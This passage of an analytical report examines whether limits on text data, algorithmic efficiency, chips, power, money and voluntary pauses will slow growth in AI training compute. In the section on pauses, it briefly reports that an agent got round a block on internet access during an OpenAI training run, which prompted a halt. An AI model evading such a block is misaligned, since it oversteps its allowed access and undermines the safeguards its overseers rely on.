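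Courts have also begun to rule on whether companies may train AI on copyrighted books. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use, meaning that copyright law allows it without the authors' consent. He did not extend this to the company's library of pirated copies. Three months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over about 500,000 books. Another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other courts.

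If each book has 100,000 words, those 500,000 books come to about 60 billion tokens, or 0.02 per cent of the estimated stock. Copyright disputes over books therefore affect the price of well-edited writing more than the total amount of text.

### Sutskever and "peak data"

The best-known statement of this view came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he argued that computing power keeps growing while the supply of text does not. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. The Decoder reported that he compared data to fossil fuel and told the audience that "we have but one internet". He expected progress to come from agents (models that carry out tasks on their own),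 synthetic data and using more compute when models answer.

The Decoder set his talk alongside reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting less from larger pretraining runs. It also cited Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, as saying that each improvement now took exponentially more effort. These diminishing returns are weak evidence of a data shortage, because the scaling laws predict that equal gains will take more and more resources even when text is plentiful.

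Sutskever repeated the argument with some qualifications a year later, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He still called the data "very clearly finite", but he did not say when it would run out, and he mentioned signs that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining. Separately, he claimed that 100 times more scale would not transform what models can do. He said companies had moved on to scaling reinforcement learning and the field needed new ideas again.

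Sutskever still wants more computing power. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in his company, Safe Superintelligence, and the two firms said the money would let the startup expand its computing power tenfold within a year, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Sutskever said the company was studying overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

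In 2023 Dario Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at 10 per cent. Villalobos and colleagues themselves expect developers to get round the shortage by using synthetic data, other kinds of data, or methods that let models learn more from each token.

### After the text runs out

A developer that had used the whole stock of human-written text could still train larger models on it. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining and estimate that it could give the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before gains level off.

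The corrected Chinchilla constants give a similar answer. With 300 trillion tokens and 15 trillion parameters, the excess loss is about 0.023, of which 0.011 comes from the finite amount of text. Adding parameters shrinks only the rest:

| Compute, relative to the first run that uses all the text | Excess loss if text also grows | Excess loss if text stays at 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
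| 10 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The shortage has little effect at first, because ten times the compute lowers the loss almost as much as it would with unlimited text. But the excess loss cannot fall below 0.011, however large the model becomes. A developer with enough text would reach that level with about 80 times the compute of the first run. On these figures, running out of text would weaken the case for each further increase in compute but would not end demand for it.

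The formula may overstate the benefit of very large models. When Chai and Xiong fixed the amount of unique text, their fitted curves reached the lowest loss at about one parameter for every three unique tokens, and further compute raised the loss. If that ratio held for 100 trillion unique tokens, the largest useful model would have around 30 trillion parameters, only twice the size of the model in the first row of the table. Their result comes from models with a few hundred million parameters, so applying it at this scale is little better than a guess.

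Paying people to write more would barely help with pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is roughly as much text as Common Crawl already holds.

Companies have so far spent far more on compute than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expect that to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in 2026 to sell training data, thinks specialised data is already scarce. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets, and that AI companies will have to spend more than $100 billion collecting data to teach them. Ho profits if companies agree with him, but his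 argument does not depend on when the web runs out, because more web pages would not help with work that people seldom write down.

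## The view that better methods will cut the need

A developer short of text, chips or money can look for training methods that need less of them. People who hold the third view expect better methods to produce much of the improvement that now comes from larger runs. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled.

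### The case for efficiency

Suppose the first model with a given ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer needs 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to 60-fold. The costs below assume the speed that the Olmo team got from each H100 chip and its price of $2 per GPU-hour.

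| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $146 million |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $16 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ | $570,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² | $41,000 |

The same gains would help a company that wanted new abilities. If efficiency grows threefold a year and frontier training compute grows fivefold, effective compute, the amount an older method would need for the same result, grows fifteenfold. A company that stopped enlarging its runs would need no extra training chips or text, and its effective compute would still grow threefold a year. Benchmark ability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so it would still improve at about 40 per cent of its old pace, or 53 per cent if efficiency grew sixfold a year.

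Some released models support this view. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, lists mid-sized models that matched or beat their larger predecessors, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Claude 3 Opus. But a smaller model can still take a long run to train, so its size is weak evidence that it needed less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, scored far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 after the same amount of training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved 2 to 5 times a year.

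### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from network design. Mixture-of-experts models are about twice as efficient as dense ones, according to earlier results collected in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Newer designs are still adding smaller gains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and these layers needed 27.7 per cent fewer training tokens to match an ordinary one.

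Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so versions that need less compute skip some comparisons or compress the information they use. FlashAttention, a widely used program, does the same arithmetic but moves less data in the chip's memory. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP, so estimates that count only FLOP leave out this gain.

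Those estimates also exclude the gains from lower-precision arithmetic. A number stored in 8 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 16, and a chip built for 8-bit numbers can process about twice as many per second. Rounding errors can spoil training, so developers keep the most sensitive calculations in higher precision.

Gundlach and colleagues measured other savings directly by training small models, changing one component at a time and recording the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A better optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters, gave less than a twofold gain. Most other changes gave less, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the network design that Transformers replaced, but the team measured only a 7.9-fold improvement with all the changes combined.

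Filtered data saves compute because the model spends fewer steps on text that teaches it little. According to Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, though the team behind one filtered collection claimed a tenfold gain. In its essay, Epoch AI gives data much more of the credit. If training efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. Epoch AI argues that better data, including text written by other models, probably explains a large part of any such gain.

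Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gives the largest savings. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

### Three measurements of the yearly gain

Anson Ho of Epoch AI led two of the best-known estimates. In the earlier one, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and their losses on three standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the true parameter count N and token count D with larger "effective" ones that grow over time:

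N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods raise the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Because compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the rate a + b. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year, but it cites a 2024 study for this and so adds no separate evidence.

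For the second estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They then assumed a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln F + b

A model's capability score can be modelled as C = k ln F + b, where F is the training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, gave an average estimate of 0.168 for k. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

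That figure is sensitive to k, which appears in the exponent. Using Llama 2 alone gives about 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. On the central estimate, better methods would raise the score by about 0.3 points a year with compute held fixed. Frontier models gained 0.55 points a year, so methods accounted for a little over half of the gain, in line with the 53 per cent above.

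The third estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given score falls once some model has reached it. He used 12 score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each level, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their training compute over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold.

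| What the researchers compared | Period or data | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after pretraining | 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Combined benchmark score, without distilled models | 179 models | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Cheapest model to reach each score | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 30,000 across levels |

The three estimates differ largely because they count different things. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which Epoch AI estimates is worth roughly a tenfold gain on some science and maths tests. Scher's figure includes reasoning models and distilled ones. Both kinds of model seem to need little compute partly because developers use it elsewhere, to answer each question at length or to train the teacher model.

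Scher's method also depends on which model reaches a score first. If that model used compute wastefully, later models will appear to have made a huge advance. In the forum discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 had distorted the result in this way. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The critic also thought that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. Scher's steepest line, at about 30,000 times a year, covers only seven months. He forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

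The lower estimates could also be too high. The 2024 method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Amodei guessed about 4 times in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A gain of several times a year is well supported for abilities that some model already has, but any exact figure is a guess.

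### Cheaper models and better models

Efficiency gains have so far improved cheap models more than the best ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, came from training compute, methods that spread across the industry, and the developer's own techniques.

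Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3 to 4 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach a score of 15 per cent, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. Training compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the top-scoring models. The share was 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the data, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

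This is evidence against the stronger form of the efficiency view, in which methods replace scale at the frontier. It doesn't rule out such a change in the future, because the companies in the data were all adding compute as fast as they could. The study also covers few reasoning models, and its pretraining rule for counting compute leaves out reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

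In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, and reported that training it had taken about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The next month it released R1, which it made by training V3 further in reasoning. R1 came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several benchmarks. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer chips. Amodei replied that companies would spend the savings on better models.

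The $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and did not show what the company had paid for its chips. R1's additional training took roughly 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost only about $290,000 at the same rental price.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the total training compute of DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the second figure speculative. OpenAI previewed o1 only four months before R1 came out. Even if general progress cut the compute needed tenfold each year, four months of it would cut compute by a factor of only 2.2. The rest of the tenfold gap must come from unusually good methods at DeepSeek, training on the outputs of other companies' models,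 or an error in the o1 estimate.

### Laboratories with little compute in 2026

DeepSeek's success raised the question of whether other developers could make up for a shortage of chips with better methods. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that efficiency probably couldn't close a gap that large. Chinese models had stayed a fairly constant distance behind the American frontier on its Capabilities Index, while the difference in training compute had grown slightly.

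Scarcity pushes these companies to take technical risks that a richer rival might avoid. But richer companies can read the same papers and copy any method that an open model reveals. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI expects American export controls on chips and China's limited chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. DeepSeek has also moved to larger runs. By the compute rule, its V4-Pro took about 2.5 times the compute estimated for R1.

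### Why following is cheaper than leading

A follower already knows that the goal is possible, and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system from limited public information. The team's system scored 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and may have used about half the compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

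A follower can also train on the leader's answers. DeepSeek did this with its own models, using R1's outputs to train smaller versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares the results on a competition maths exam (AIME), a set of maths problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
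| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distillation took only about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used more than 8,000 times as many. The student models still needed their own pretraining, and the smaller ones' scores dropped far more on AIME and GPQA than on MATH. A developer can therefore make distillation look very efficient by choosing an easy test. Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but doubts that it could cut it tenfold.

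Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates at 100 billion tokens. In its prospectus, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who violated its terms of service, according to a Barron's article in Mint. That would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months. The reporter thought these customers probably included AI companies training on Claude's answers, but the article gives no separate figure for them.

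Companies also distil from their own larger models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, claimed in 2024 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to produce training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, Sonnet's efficiency depended on the large training run for Opus. The newsletter Understanding AI doubted that this fully explained why Opus was not released, since a much better model would probably have sold at a high price.

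Developers can distil another company's model only if they have access to its outputs, and that company can keep its best model private or choose who may use it. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning on the new model's own attempts. Distillation can make an existing ability much cheaper to reproduce, but someone must first pay to develop that ability.

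### The compute spent on finding savings

Discovering better methods takes compute. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute AI developers pay for goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy a good deal from others, spend much more on experiments than on final training. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

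Some methods instead bring larger gains at larger scale, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that these account for most past progress. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as runs got larger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gave the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. The move to Chinchilla's balance of text and parameters added another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. Together these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale.

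If that is right, some of the yearly gain in efficiency comes from larger budgets. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but compared with ordinary dense Transformers it is always twice as efficient, with no yearly gain. A company that stopped adding compute might then improve much more slowly than the 40 or 53 per cent calculated earlier, and would have fewer chips with which to find the next large improvement.

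Easy gains also run out. The economist Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that developers can remove duplicated text or correct the balance between text and parameters only once, after which each further gain takes more research.

However, the evidence that gains from better methods depend on scale is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the curves by several orders of magnitude. They ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI notes in its essay that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by a scale effect. Developers may be able to keep finding such improvements on a fixed budget, though they would still need compute to test them.

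## The view that chips, power, money or rules will end the growth first

Some limits on growth would leave demand unmet without lowering it. A developer facing a chip shortage still wants the larger run and will start it when the chips arrive. Other limits would lower demand itself, because a developer that expects too little revenue from a larger run won't want one even if chips are available.

### Chips

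According to Epoch AI, compute for frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends last, the largest run's share of the world's chips will double each year.

If a training run used 1 per cent of the work that all AI chips can do in a year, and that total grew as fast as chip sales, the run's share would double each year. It would reach 8 per cent after three years and 64 per cent after six, and the run would need every AI chip in the world after about 6.6 years. Starting from a quarter of 1 per cent would add only two years.

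A single company reaches its limit sooner, because it can use only the chips it owns or rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A run that started at 1 per cent of the world total would need all of that share in less than four years, even if OpenAI stopped serving customers and running experiments.

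For now the leading companies can avoid this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calls its estimates tentative, and measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| At the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| All working AI chips in the world | about 16 million |

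These three companies had between 20 and 30 per cent of the total, depending on how long new chips take to go into service. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta had perhaps another 15 per cent, so the five together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, customers running open models, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and other uses.

Frontier labs have less and less room to grow faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five, after which they could grow little faster than the total. Epoch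 AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and it considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Growth in compute would slow but not stop, because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

Some demand is already going unmet. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. Anthropic states in its share prospectus that customer demand "exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

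### Time

Epoch AI bases its estimate that runs longer than about nine months don't pay on the cost of starting early. A developer that starts a run today is largely tied to today's chips and methods, while one that waits gets better ones. A simple calculation shows how this sets a best length. For a run that has to finish on a given date and lasts T years:

effective compute ∝ T × e^(−rT)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, while the second shrinks because a longer run has to start earlier, with older technology. Here r is the combined rate at which methods and chips improve, and the product is highest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold combined. Then r is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's central estimate (interval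 6.1 to 14.2 months). If methods improved tenfold a year, the best length would be less than five months.

Training runs may reach the limit on training time around 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier models released since 2020. If that growth ended and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the largest run's share of the world's chips would double about every two years instead of every year. Unlike a chip shortage, this limit lowers demand for longer runs, because developers would rather stop and start again.

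Developers could add chips faster instead, but the wait for them gets longer as the orders grow. In an essay based on figures from 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait at each level of spending on compute:

| What the company needs | Spending | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
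| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time needed to build it. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in one go, since nobody knows what the resulting models would earn. Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it brings in, and then decide on the next, so longer build times delay each decision and slow growth. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for longer build times moved the date to about 2035.

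Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large, and noted that xAI had built Colossus in 122 days. OpenAI has not slowed down so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The essay also gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Companies can also make up for part of the wait by ordering early, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

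### Power and memory

A gigawatt data centre needs about as much electricity as a million American homes, and builders take about 2.1 years to finish one. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, much of the construction must have been under way by the end of 2025.

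Supplying power to a data centre can take longer than constructing the building. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to construct. Epoch AI used two to three years in its table because it thought AI companies' demand would remove some of the usual obstacles. New sites also need a connection to the grid. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees American electricity markets, ordered all six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its own data centres need, bring new generation online and use less power at peak times. It has not yet settled how to apply these promises to capacity it leases in existing data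 centres.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay power connections, and that chips and data-centre equipment could run short, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. This is weak evidence of a current shortage, because a prospectus lists whatever might go wrong. The evidence is better for memory, the chips that hold a model's parameters and data while it runs. ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026) reports that Barclays analysts credited strong sales at server makers more to memory costs than to companies adopting AI, and thought component shortages might be keeping prices high. Such shortages mostly leave demand unmet, though high enough prices also reduce it because fewer runs are worth their cost.

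Epoch AI first studied these limits together in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), which concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. At the speed the Olmo team got from each H100, a run of that size would take all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 a year. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, the same run could then be done in a year with about 1 per cent of it.

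The 2024 study mainly covered what builders could physically supply. Epoch AI's later work adds investors' caution and competition for a limited number of chips, both of which make a slowdown before 2030 more likely. Epoch has also raised its estimate of the growth in training compute from about fourfold a year to fivefold, so developers would reach any given ceiling sooner. Yet in November 2026 it still stated on its trends page that increases in compute, costs and data-centre size "appear set to continue through 2030". That fits poorly with its May newsletter, in which it expected the leading companies to run out of room to grow within a few years.

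### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $202 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 108 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies that ANI (2026) summarised. Analysts expect the four to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027. Four quarters at the latest pace would come to $808 billion, so this forecast implies much slower growth. Allowing for better chips, that spending would roughly double the new computing power bought each year, compared with the 2.5-fold growth of recent sales. Jefferies thinks the companies could fall short of the forecast, and wrote that the investment cycle "may have peaked".

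Investors began to pull back in October. After Barclays downgraded Dell, HPE and NetApp, their shares fell by 7 to 11 per cent in a day, and the cloud company CoreWeave dropped 15 per cent. The research firm Gartner estimated that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover their announced spending and its financing costs and earn a 12 per cent return. It forecast revenue of at most $3.6 trillion over the period and expected trillions of dollars in write-downs. It also predicted that 80 per cent of neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, would lose their independence by 2030.

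By late November the worry had spread to debt. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18 per cent, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, and the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached records. Bond yields matter more than share prices because neoclouds borrow to build. A company that has to borrow at 18 per cent can afford far fewer data centres, even if customers are waiting for them. Share prices moved both ways. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing on 19 November, and its shares fell below the $83 offer price within days but closed at $106.45 on 30 November.

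When credit is expensive, demand goes unmet because builders can't pay for the capacity their customers want. If Gartner's forecast proved right and the revenue never came, demand itself would fall because companies would want fewer chips. Either would take time to affect Anthropic's training, because the company has already signed for much of its future capacity.

In September 2026 Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. It can't cancel about 80 per cent of this, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity:

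| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161.2 billion |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion |

These four contracts add up to about $414 billion. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less than $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, it has to pay the difference. Deals with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion were mostly cancellable at 90 days' notice, so they are the easiest part to cut.

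The total rose further in the November version of the prospectus, which lists $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. The 80 per cent share applies to the September total and may not hold for November's.

Paying for all this will take much more revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. It had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, so it could cover a shortfall for some time.

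These contracts would slow any fall in Anthropic's demand for compute. If revenue disappoints, the company would save little by leaving the chips idle, so it has reason to keep training and look for more customers. It could stop signing new contracts, but the old ones would keep its compute high for years unless it failed to pay. A downturn would therefore mostly threaten projects that nobody has yet ordered.

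### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Some companies have held back training by choice. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that had got round a block on internet access during a training run. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of its new safeguards. The run held back in August still went ahead, so that pause delayed the demand for compute instead of removing it.

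Anthropic followed on 30 November, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 further employees to safety and security projects.

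Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. The prospectus of 26 October had told investors about a delay of more than a month, yet Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November. The blog's author accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

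Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run can start in January with better methods. The delay does not reduce the capacity Anthropic has promised to buy, and the company can use those chips for other work until January.

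### Proposals for shared limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants governments to slow the whole industry. He proposes laws based on these principles: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier, which would block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely.

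The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. In Lifland's model, the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks. Neither limits how many chips a company may use. Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, as well as an immediate pause while the United States seeks a deal with China. A cap would legally prevent companies from using as much compute as they wanted, even if they could afford it.

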